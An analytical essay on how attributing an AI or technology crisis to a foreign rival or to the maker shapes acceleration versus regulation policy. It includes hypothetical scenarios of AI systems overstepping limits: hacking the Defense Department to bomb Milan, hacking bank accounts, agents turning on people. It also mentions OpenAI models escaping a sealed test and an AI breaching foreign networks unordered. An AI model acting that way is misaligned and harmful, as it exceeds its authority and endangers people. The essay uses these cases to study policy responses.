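# Blaming a Foreign Rival or Blaming the Technology: How Attribution Shapes Policy After a Crisis

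## The claim and how it can be tested

Attribution is a judgement about who or what caused a harm. When a dangerous technology such as a reactor, a nerve agent, software or artificial intelligence (AI) hurts people, blame can fall on a foreign rival who used it, or on the technology itself and the people who build and run it. The claim is that blaming a rival pushes governments to build faster, while blaming the technology or its makers pushes them to regulate.

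On an internet forum about AI risk, someone suggested that an accident with a million deaths would be enough to slow the race to build AI. A commenter replied that it depends on who or what killed whom, and how, and gave two imagined examples. In the first, somebody asks an American-made AI to find a way to get the 2026 Olympics moved, and it hacks the US Department of Defense and drops a nuclear weapon on Milan. The commenter thought this would probably lead people to push back against the race. In the second, a Chinese-made AI kills millions of people in Taiwan to give China an opportunity to seize control, which the commenter thought could speed the race up. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on which events short of catastrophe might alert governments to a larger danger, makes a similar argument about AI-aided attacks on critical infrastructure: a hostile state would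 receive the backlash that might otherwise have fallen on the technology.

The intuition is plausible, but the two stories differ in nearly every respect. Milan is an accident and Taiwan is an attack, and the weapons, the victims and the stakes for the United States also differ. If Washington did react differently to the two, the culprit's nationality would be only one of several possible reasons. Most of the difficulties in testing the claim already appear in this pair.

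A rival-blamed crisis is a shock that the public blames mainly on a foreign adversary. A maker-blamed crisis is one that the public blames mainly on the technology or on those who build or run it. Both definitions concern what people believe, which may not match what happened. The second also groups the machine with its manufacturer, and people do seem willing to blame a machine. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about an ordinary user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI a mean blame score of 78 and the user 45. The Milan story also involves a harmless request carried out by harmful means, so it would probably become a maker-blamed crisis. However, the vignette did not include a developer, so the scores do not measure how much participants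 would have blamed the company.

Acceleration is policy that makes a country develop, fund or deploy a technology faster, usually to match or beat a rival. Regulation means binding limits or duties on a technology or its makers, including bans, safety rules, liability and arms-control treaties. The claim has two parts, either of which could be true without the other. Crises blamed on a rival should lead to more acceleration, and to less regulation, than crises blamed on the technology's makers.

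### Technical and political attribution

CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a collection of governments' published positions on cyberattacks from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence research centre, includes a 2022 Canadian statement that distinguishes three kinds of attribution. The distinction is useful for any technology. Technical attribution identifies the actor behind an attack, political attribution publicly denounces that actor, and legal attribution makes a state responsible for a wrongful act under international law. Finland calls public attribution a sovereign choice and primarily a political one, and France holds that a victim state that has identified the culprit has no duty to name it. International law does not oblige a government that names a culprit to publish its evidence.

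*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* divides the technical question into tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the adversary ultimately responsible. An investigator can be sure about the machine but have little more than a guess about the adversary.

Political attribution matters most for the claim because voters and most legislators react to what officials tell them. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 cases in which a government body had attributed a cyber operation to another state through official channels: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Only some of these statements mentioned evidence, and few gave a level of confidence. Governments publicly blame another state to mark the behaviour as unacceptable, deter a repeat or raise awareness of the threat.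 They also have reasons to stay silent, since naming a state can expose intelligence and provoke that state. The public record of crises blamed on a rival therefore leaves out those that governments chose to keep quiet about. It probably over-represents times when officials were already willing to confront the rival and may have wanted to build faster anyway.

### Two scales

A government can pursue racing and restraint at the same time, as American governments have, though people often talk as if more of one must mean less of the other. According to *Our History*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official account, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made one agency responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics came to think the agency's safety rules were too lax, and in 1974 Congress abolished it but kept both policies, assigning the two jobs to different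 bodies.

American AI policy in late 2026 has the same mixture. President Trump has declared that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. His White House has also given the developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). TheLLM-focused article also describes a Senate bill that would require official approval before the release of an advanced model, which it says would in effect formalise what the administration already does. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of bills in Congress, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow.

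The public does not consistently choose between safety and competition either. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. At least 59% must therefore have held both views. An older survey, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, found a similar pattern. It asked Americans whether the country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and separately whether it should work hard to cooperate with China on the dangers. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, which means they were almost unrelated.

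Some pollsters make respondents choose between stricter AI rules and a lead over China. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead. But a forced choice cannot show how many respondents wanted both.

With two scales there are four possible responses to a crisis:

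| | Little or no new regulation | Substantial new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial acceleration | Build faster with no new limits: the response to expect after a rival-blamed crisis, if the claim is right | Build faster under new rules |
| Little or no acceleration | Carry on as before | Add limits without a build-up: the response to expect after a maker-blamed crisis, if the claim is right |

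If a government responds to a crisis blamed on a foreign rival by both speeding up development and adding new rules, that supports the claim only partly at best. The faster development fits the claim, but whether the regulation fits depends on how much regulation would have followed a comparable crisis blamed on the technology's maker. If governments did both after every sort of crisis, in about the same proportions, blame would not be affecting their response.

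Export controls are hard to classify because they count as regulation, since they bind domestic firms, but are usually meant to hold a rival back. If they are the only new rules after a crisis, they are poor evidence that a government has turned towards restraint.

### Why before-and-after stories are weak evidence

It is hard to learn much from a single crisis, although the easiest way to argue for the claim is to pick one and describe whom or what people blamed and what the government did next.

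Attacks and accidents differ in more than who or what caused them. *The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) simulated how a city of a million adults would respond to three disasters at a theme park, each of which killed 500 people. Two months later, 20% of the simulated residents were still fearful after an accidental propane explosion, 24% after a terrorist bomb and 44% after an anthrax attack. Burns and Slovic built in part of this ranking by giving each event a "risk signal" based on survey answers and conversations with first responders, so the model does not prove that people fear attacks more. It is more useful for showing what else can differ between events. The propane investigation lasted 10 days, the bomb investigation 30 and the anthrax investigation 60, and longer investigations prolonged both news coverage and fear. The gap in fear between the two attacks was five times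 the gap between the bomb and the accident. The propane scenario also leaves out negligence, which Burns and Slovic note could make an accident cause extensive outrage. Comparing a real attack with a real accident therefore mixes the effect of who is blamed with the effects of these other differences.

Officials may also choose whom to blame to suit a policy. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If officials who already want a build-up blame a rival to win votes for it, rival blame and acceleration will repeatedly appear together, even though the officials wanted the build-up before they blamed the rival. Social scientists call the struggle over whose account prevails a framing contest.

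Such a contest is usually possible because most harms have a long chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people tend to look only at the last link, the person who misused a system or the system that failed, and then aim policy at that link. They recommend also asking what made the risky step attractive, such as pressure from competitors. A causal story is an account that focuses on one link to explain why a harm happened, assign responsibility, and suggest a remedy. People can honestly tell different causal stories about the same disaster because they can focus on different links.

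Timing also makes the claim harder to test, because a policy that follows a crisis may have been coming anyway. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of Americans surveyed in spring 2025, before the AI incidents that matter most here, already rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Shocks can also overlap. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a week in July 2026 when a strong new Chinese model came out, prompting the usual talk of who is winning, and news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test. A law passed that autumn could have been influenced by either event, or by neither.

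### Four tests

Better evidence has to hold more of these things still. Four kinds of comparison do so, each more tightly than the one before.

The loosest test compares similar shocks that were blamed on different culprits. The shocks should involve the same technology, cause comparable damage, and occur not too many years apart, in the same country if possible. The claim is supported if, over several such pairs, the shock blamed on a rival led to more acceleration and the shock blamed on the technology's maker led to more regulation. It is weakened if policy went the same way after both shocks, or if the difference follows something else, such as the death toll or which remedy officials had ready. No two shocks match perfectly, as the theme-park simulation illustrates, so a single pair is weak evidence.

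In double-blame cases, people blame both a foreign attacker and a domestic maker or operator for one event. These cases don't need to be matched with others, because the damage, the date and the government are the same for everybody. They are probably common with AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted more than 200 recorded incidents into intentional and unintentional harms, and found that several mechanisms can operate together and that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. The claim is supported if the committees, agencies and newspapers that stress the attacker call for a build-up while those that stress the maker call for rules. The support would be stronger if policy shifted as the emphasis did. It would count against the claim if the legislators who were angriest at the foreign attacker responded by writing duties for the domestic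 firm. The weakness of this test is that people choose whom to emphasize. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans call it important for the United States to lead in AI, against 34% of Democrats. A party that cares more about leading may also be quicker to blame the rival, in which case its policy preference would be causing its blame.

Re-attribution, a change in the accepted culprit, comes closer to isolating the effect of blame because the event itself stays the same. For example, investigators might trace an apparent attack to a domestic fault. Support for a build-up should then fall and support for regulation should rise, and both shifts should come after the news. It weakens the claim if policy doesn't change, or if it had already changed before the news.

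Small versions of this are common. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount how investigators then established that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. This re-attribution cannot test the claim, because blame moved from the machine to the people who built it and so stayed on the maker's side. Blame can also move without new facts. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, and about a third assigned some fault to the AI system. When the researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, the AI's share often moved to the victim and the user.

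The American anthrax letters of 2001 show why the effect of a change in attribution can be hard to interpret. The letters killed five people, and investigators took time to rule out international terrorism. Burns and Slovic report that large programmes of bioterrorism research and stockpiling still followed, and that calls for preparedness continued after the fear had faded. Taken alone, this counts against the claim, but the letters came just after the attacks of September 11, which gave people separate reasons to worry about foreign terrorists. A programme with a budget and staff also rarely closes because its original justification has changed, so a change in attribution is most informative when it comes before the policy is established.

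Randomised experiments provide the strongest test of the claim. A researcher writes one account of a disaster and randomly assigns each reader a version that blames either a foreign rival or a careless maker. Readers then answer separate questions about acceleration and regulation. With enough readers, a difference between the groups' policy preferences must come from the change of culprit. The results support the claim if readers who see the rival favour acceleration more and readers who see the careless maker favour regulation more. They count against it if the groups do not differ, or if support for both policies rises by the same amount whichever culprit readers see.

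GovAI's survey shows roughly how this works. Its researchers randomly assigned some respondents to read one of three short news articles. One urged the country to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third added an appeal to common humanity to that warning. Only the plain arms-race warning had much effect, lowering agreement with more military AI investment by 27%. But the articles varied the argument, and none described a disaster or assigned blame for one.

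An experiment to test the claim has to do more than swap one country's name for another. Readers who learn that a Chinese system killed people may assume the harm was deliberate, so every version of the story has to say whether it was, and give the same answer. The effect of hostility to the rival is harder to separate out. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading, which suggests that the worry comes from views of China and has little to do with AI. A version in which the culprit is a friendly foreign country would help to show whether readers are reacting to a rival or to any foreign country. Even then, the experiment would measure what readers say they want, and a government may do something else.

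## The view that blame sets the direction of policy

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people treat a bad condition as a public problem only when they think human action caused it and could change it. Somebody has to connect the harm to a cause, and the choice of cause largely determines who is held responsible and what the remedy should be. Stone was writing about politics in general, but her account of these causal stories is the best theoretical basis for the claim that blame sets the direction of technology policy.

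### Four types of cause

*Developing Causal Stories*, part of a textbook on public administration, summarises the four types of cause that Stone distinguished in her 2002 book. An accidental cause is fate or bad luck, such as a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm. The textbook's examples include cigarette manufacturers that kept selling cigarettes after they had evidence that smoking was harmful. An inadvertent cause is a well-meant policy with an unintended result, such as a free-trade policy that was supposed to help poor countries but led to the exploitation of their workers. A mechanical cause works through something that has no will of its own but that people designed, programmed or trained to produce a result. Officials sometimes offer mechanical explanations for what began as a human mistake. In 2018 human error led Hawaii's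 emergency service to send a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

People could apply any of the four types of account to the same event. Suppose an AI system shuts down a city's electricity. The table gives an imagined account of each type, with a remedy that would seem natural to someone who believed it.

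| Type of cause | Account of the blackout | Who is responsible | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A freak storm damaged the sensors that the system relied on | Nobody | Repairs and backup generators |
| Intentional | A foreign intelligence service ordered the shutdown | The foreign state | Retaliation, stronger defences, better cyberweapons |
| Inadvertent | The power company installed the system to save money and did not foresee the failure | The power company | Testing and licensing before use |
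| Mechanical | The system did what its developer had trained it to do, in conditions where that was harmful | The developer | Design standards and liability |

A government's choice between building and regulating may depend on whether the law can reach the culprit. Nearly all crises blamed on a rival involve an intentional cause. Those blamed on a maker can involve an inadvertent or mechanical cause, but some involve an intentional one, as with the cigarette manufacturers, so intent can't be what decides the choice. A government can fine, license or close a domestic company that does harm, but against a foreign state it has to defend itself, retaliate, negotiate or try to become stronger. This version of the claim is more persuasive than one that relies only on people being angrier with foreigners.

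*One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that jump from animals to humans, separates the causal story, which consists of a villain and a victim, from the hero and the solution. Political opponents fight over who the villain is partly because that choice limits who can plausibly be the hero. Stone described such conflicts as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility" (quoted in Warnement, 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*).

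Policy does not always follow from who or what is blamed. *Measles, Media and Memory* used Stone's types of cause to analyse newspaper coverage of measles in the United States. Just after the vaccine arrived, journalists treated the disease as an accident of nature. Later they blamed people who did not understand the value of vaccination and politicians who did not realise that budget cuts would spread disease. Most recently they have blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associated inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional causes with conservatives, so by that measure the coverage became more conservative. Vaccination policy became more liberal over the same period, with a larger federal role and more local power to require vaccination. This is only a partial counterexample, since compulsory vaccination is a fairly natural response to people who refuse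 vaccines, but it shows that the type of cause is not enough to predict the policy.

### Attribution without backlash

The 2026 essay on warning shots applies similar reasoning to AI. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, and it supports the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has called for an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. The essay sets out criteria for an event that could persuade governments to act. The event would have to be likely, come before it was too late, and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. A workable policy would have to be ready, with well-placed people to argue for it. The two remaining criteria, attribution and backlash, matter most for the claim about blame.

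Attribution, in the essay's narrow sense, means that people perceive AI as the cause of the event, whether or not it was. Backlash means that the event makes people hostile to further AI development rather than enthusiastic about it. An event can easily meet one criterion without the other.

People may credit AI with a large effect without blaming it for anything, and military success is the clearest case. The US military's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse sensor data and find targets, has an estimated 80,000 users. The essay reports that image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and that language models then made it five times faster again. Officers who see this have no doubt that AI is responsible for the speedup, and they are likely to want more of it. If a rival had an equally good system, they would want to get ahead.

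The essay predicts that a pandemic would fail both criteria. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look the same as a natural one. The best evidence might be in an AI company's records, but the company may not have kept them, or may prefer to hide them. Even if investigators established that AI was involved, doctors would probably be using AI to fight the disease, which would give governments a reason to invest in it. With armed police robots, the public might blame the robot's manufacturer or the police department rather than the developers of the underlying AI. Any regulation that followed would then miss the companies that MIRI most wants to restrain.

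The essay argues that the next attackers of critical infrastructure will almost certainly use AI, because capable systems are now widely available. Attribution is less certain, but the essay suggests that investigators could detect the AI's part fairly easily, especially if the system acted autonomously. It argues that a backlash against AI is unlikely and that people would most likely demand AI-powered defences. If a hostile state were responsible, the attack would probably come during a larger crisis or a war, when the public would pay little attention to how companies develop AI and would direct its anger at the rival instead. However, if attacks were frequent and harmful enough, people might stop believing that AI-powered defence could keep up with AI-powered attack, and turn against the technology.

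The idea that blaming a rival reduces backlash against the technology assumes that people have a limited amount of blame to give. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a philosophical paper about lifestyle-related disease, partly supports this. It argues that when people identify one responsible agent, they tend to hold others less responsible, though logic does not require it. For example, if two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have been fatal, both are fully responsible. The paper suggests that people do this because they notice only some of the conditions necessary for an event. They say that lightning caused a fire and do not mention the oxygen. After a foreign cyberattack, people may likewise blame the attacker and overlook the AI system.

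*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found that participants blamed a human more than an AI for the same action. They also saw a tool that used a language model to act as more of a cause than the model itself. Both results suggest that a foreign operator would draw blame away from the company that trained the model. But in an experiment about making money, participants blamed the AI more than the user. A rival that ordered a specific attack would therefore probably draw more blame than one that gave a vague instruction and lost control of the result.

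### A laboratory as the culprit

An earlier post on the same forum defends the other half of the claim, that blaming the maker leads to regulation. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, by the pseudonymous user lc (2022), replies to people who thought that even a terrible AI accident would change nothing. These people pointed to COVID-19, which had killed millions without making governments take pandemics much more seriously.

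lc's counterexample was the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody conclusively died of it, yet in lc's account anti-nuclear activists were then able to get so much regulation that new plants no longer made economic sense. The explanation offered is that a disease is natural, so there are only dull institutional failures to complain about, whereas a reactor accident provides scapegoats and an industry to punish. If the media could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company's AI laboratory, lc expected AI research to come close to shutting down.

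In the comments, lc described how this might happen. A company such as Google or Facebook releases an AI agent that is fairly good at war games but can't do creative research. Customers install it in household devices, infrastructure and military equipment. A group of these agents then openly turns against people and kills many of them. Everybody knows who sold the product, so politicians compete to condemn the company most visibly, and Congress sets up a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). lc did not expect this to happen, reasoning that an AI able to cause such a disaster could probably kill everyone.

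Comments on the post weakened its argument. One commenter listed other differences between the two disasters. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own territory with domestic rules, while pandemics cross borders. Voters notice the cost of preparing for a pandemic more than the growth they lose to nuclear regulation. The anti-nuclear movement was larger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. lc agreed that these differences were a better explanation than the post's, which leaves blame as one cause among several. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, thought that a warning shot could either delay advanced AI or bring it closer, and that the post's title was too confident.

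Somebody else pointed out that the pressure for nuclear regulation had left military programmes largely untouched. By analogy, an AI accident might lead to regulation that does little to slow the race, such as a ban on the public buying powerful chips while the leading laboratories carry on. The culprit might also stay in dispute for too long. One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with experts divided over whether to blame an AI, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. In this scenario, there is a fairly convincing case a year later that it was an AI, but the disaster is no longer news.

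lc's own comparison with September 11 causes a further difficulty. The post predicts that the long-term response to an AI catastrophe would resemble the response to those attacks, which included a new Department of Homeland Security, larger budgets for the intelligence agencies and a war in the wrong country. As an argument about scale this is reasonable, because governments can react enormously when they have somebody to blame. However, the culprits in 2001 were foreign, and the result was a much larger security state. In direction, the example fits the claim about rivals better than the claim about laboratories.

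### Who takes charge, and who rallies

The choice of culprit affects who in government leads the response. According to Warnement, Stone's book notes that causal stories give certain people legitimacy as "fixers" and help to create new political alliances. After a foreign attack, the natural fixers are the defence ministry and the intelligence agencies. They hold the secret evidence about the attacker, and they offer the head of government the options they know how to carry out, such as striking back or buying better weapons. After a product fails, a regulator or an accident investigator is more likely to lead, and its options are recalls, licences and fines. Whichever agency leads can then use the crisis to ask for staff and money, which makes its approach harder to reverse. The choice of agency does not fully determine the policy, since a defence ministry can also impose strict safety rules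 on its contractors.

A foreign attack may also produce a rally effect, the rise in support for a national leader that often follows an international crisis. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from about 50% to about 90% in the two weeks after the September 11 attacks. For a while, it is politically risky for opponents to criticise the government, and people who want to slow a technology down can look as if they want to weaken the country. After an accident at a domestic laboratory, politicians can instead win support by criticising the company that runs it.

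But a rally mostly gives the leader more freedom, and the leader still has to decide how to use it. A president who wanted a treaty could use the extra support to pursue one. The effect favours acceleration only if the leader already wants to build or the public demands it. Survey experiments can test whether anger at an attacker creates such a demand.

### The cost of holding back alone

The last mechanism does not depend on emotion. Even a calm government that fears a technology may refuse to slow down if it expects its rival to keep going. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how a crisis could change that decision.

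Suppose racing has a value of zero. If a government and its rival both hold back, the government gains S, the benefit of avoiding a shared danger. If it holds back alone, it loses L, the harm from falling behind. If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected value of restraint is pS − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(S + L).

With S = 10 and L = 20, the threshold is 20/30, or about 0.67. The table shows what different crises could do.

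| Situation | S | L | p | Threshold | Value of restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival seems trustworthy | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.67 | +4 | Hold back |
| The rival then attacks | 10 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.67 | −8 | Race |
| The rival seems unpredictable | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −5 | Race |
| An accident at home then reveals the danger | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.40 | +5 | Hold back |

The attack ends restraint by lowering p from 0.8 to 0.4, although the technology is no less dangerous than before. The accident makes the shared danger, S, look three times as bad. This lowers the threshold to 0.4, so a government can now hold back even though it trusts its rival no more than it did. An attack can also raise L, because falling behind looks worse when the rival has just shown that it is hostile. If L rose from 20 to 60 and p stayed at 0.8, the threshold would be 0.86, which is above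 p, so restraint would again end.

In a double-blame case, an attack also reveals how dangerous the technology is. Suppose p falls to 0.4 and S rises to 30. The expected gain and the expected loss are then both 12, so the government has no reason to prefer either course. The model therefore makes no prediction about such cases until someone can say which effect is larger.

A more elaborate model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), gives some support to the part about rivals. Two states are in a race and gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more capable version that is likelier to win the race but also likelier to cause a disaster that harms both. In the model, more enmity between the states never made a disaster less likely, and often made it more likely. If the United States were developing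 a new weapon, for example, Britain would probably not cut corners to catch up, but Russia might. A state that is too far behind to catch up may not gamble even against an enemy, so the effect of an attack should depend on how close the race is. The model also suggests that accidents may not make states more cautious. If an accident teaches engineers how to make the technology safer, states may deploy more dangerous versions than they would have risked before.

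There are reasons to expect both p and S to be low for AI before any crisis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so it is difficult to check whether a rival is holding back. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, which an accident could provide. Some Americans believe that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world, which makes L enormous, and companies that want fewer rules have a reason to encourage this belief. In 2024, without waiting for a crisis, a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues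 do not think China is yet bent on such a race. If they are right, Washington may be underestimating p.

An accident in the rival's country can change both S and p. Suppose Washington puts p at 0.5 before a Chinese laboratory loses control of an AI system. If the accident raises S to 30 and frightens Beijing into strict limits, p might rise to 0.7, and restraint would be worth +15 to the United States. But if Beijing hid the accident, or the accident exposed a secret programme more advanced than anybody had suspected, p might fall to 0.3. Restraint would then be worth −5, and the United States would keep racing with a technology it now considered three times as dangerous.

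S might also rise less after a foreign accident than after a domestic one, because people can blame foreign carelessness. lc thought that American laboratories doing gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, escaped new restrictions after COVID-19 because the virus had not come from one of them. If a Chinese AI accident raised S only from 10 to 15, the threshold would still be 0.57, and a government that put p at 0.5 would keep racing.

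## The view that interests choose whom to blame

Sceptics of the claim that blame shapes policy think that politicians, agencies and companies mostly know which policy they want before a disaster happens, and then blame whoever or whatever makes that policy look necessary. On this view, if investigators had found a different culprit, the same people would have asked for the same policy and given another reason for it.

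### Crisis exploitation

The best-known academic version of this idea is *Crisis exploitation* (2009), by the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell. They define crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of crisis language to change how much support officeholders or policies have. After a disaster, people argue about how serious it was, what caused it and what should change, and the paper sorts their accounts into three frames. In the first, the event was an unfortunate incident and nothing needs to change. In the second, it threatened something valuable in the existing order, so people should defend the agencies and policies that protect it. In the third, it exposed the failings of the existing order, so officials should lose their jobs and the policy should be dropped. After a foreign cyberattack that used an American AI model, the government might prefer the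 second frame, and critics who had long wanted rules for the company would prefer the third.

Two contests follow. In the political one, opponents decide whether to blame the people in office, and officeholders decide whether to accept or deny responsibility. In the policy one, reformers choose between demanding fundamental change and asking for modest change, while defenders of the existing policy choose between resisting all change and trying to contain it. If reformers demand fundamental change and defenders resist any change, the result is stalemate unless the reformers are strong enough to force the change through. If both sides are willing to compromise, they negotiate small adjustments. The size of the change therefore depends on who has the votes as well as on what happened in the crisis.

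Boin and colleagues drew on 15 cases, including the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina, the German floods of 2002 and the Madrid train bombings of 2004. They suggest that leaders escape blame more easily when the cause seems to lie outside the government, when they have not been in office long, and when experts rather than politicians run the inquiry. These are hypotheses, because the effects of each factor cannot be separated across 15 such different cases. If the first is right, a government that had neglected to supervise its AI companies would have a good reason to emphasize a foreign attacker's role, since the attacker is well outside the government.

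The 2004 Madrid train bombings show how hard it is to tell whether blame drives policy or follows from existing interests. The bombs killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. The conservative government, which had sent troops to Iraq against strong public opposition, blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. It had a reason to prefer that explanation, since voters might think the war had provoked an Islamist attack. Police soon found evidence against Islamist militants, and many voters concluded that the government had misled them. The Socialists won the election and brought the troops home within weeks. The change of culprit may well have helped them win, but they had promised before the bombing to withdraw the troops unless the United Nations took charge in Iraq.

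### When a victim accuses and when it keeps quiet

A government can know who attacked it and still choose not to accuse the attacker publicly. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In the model, an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to accuse it publicly. The attacker may be vulnerable, meaning that an accusation would hurt it, for instance by exposing it to retaliation or diplomatic embarrassment. A knowledgeable victim can tell whether its attacker is vulnerable. Other victims have to guess, either because they cannot prove who attacked them or because they do not know whether an accusation would hurt the attacker.

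Whether a victim should accuse its attacker depends on the consequences of accusation and of silence. Accusing a vulnerable attacker benefits the victim, but accusing an invulnerable one makes the victim look weak and may invite further retaliation. Silence also has a drawback, because the public may ask why the government is doing nothing. This drawback is greater when everybody knows the government is well informed.

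| What the victim knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The attacker is vulnerable | Accuse it |
| The attacker is not vulnerable | Accuse it only if silence would cost more than a futile accusation |
| It cannot tell | Accuse it if the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is high enough |

A numerical example shows how the last case works. Suppose a victim gains 10 by accusing a vulnerable attacker, loses 20 by accusing an invulnerable one, and loses 5 by staying silent. If the attacker is vulnerable with probability v, an accusation has an average payoff of 10v − 20(1 − v), which is better than −5 when v is above 0.5. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 14, the threshold falls to 0.2. A government that put v at 0.3 would then switch from silence to accusation without learning anything new about the attack.

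Edwards and colleagues apply the model to several real cases. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria probably knew who had done it but had no good way to respond, and it did not blame Israel. Japan likewise did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare-earth exports to force the release of a detained fishing captain. The United States was slow to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and did so as public pressure grew. President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Russia. If he was right, the main reason to accuse Russia was how Americans would have viewed continued silence.

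This supports the sceptics' claim that public blame depends on the accuser's incentives as well as the evidence. It gives less support to the claim that accusers choose whom to blame to suit a policy they already favour, because nobody in the model begins with a favourite policy, and the incentive to accuse comes partly from public anger, which the attack itself may cause. The model also treats the victim as a single actor, with no lobbyists or rival ministries, and gives it no domestic company to blame instead. It does not cover accusations that the victim knows to be false, though it could describe an accusation made on doubtful evidence. Critics say the United States made such an accusation in 1981, when it charged that the Soviet Union was behind "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia.

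One result is that when a third party or an accident causes damage, the victim may mistakenly accuse another state and start a conflict between two governments that had been at peace. An AI system that broke into foreign networks without orders could set off such a conflict, particularly if the victim's government was under pressure to name a culprit.

### China as a reason not to regulate

In American AI policy, the rival is nearly always China. Lobbyists usually describe China as a competitor that might get ahead, and seldom blame it for a particular disaster. Their lobbying is therefore only indirect evidence about blame after a crisis, but it shows that an argument is ready to use when one comes.

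In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that each month gained does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would, so a country should win the race first and deal with the dangers afterwards. It depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules slow companies down appreciably, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. Abiri disputes all three. One piece of evidence against the first is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a public ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

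Abiri concludes that the argument survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. This doesn't quite follow, because people can sincerely believe in a policy that fails. The companies' submissions to the government are better evidence. In March 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright restrictions on training data. Using one threat to justify everything the company wants looks more like a lobbying strategy than a threat assessment,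 although OpenAI could reply that its Chinese competitors don't worry about American copyright.

The argument is also older than ChatGPT. In 2018, the public was blaming Facebook after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of the company's users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His notes for the hearing, which a photographer captured, also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

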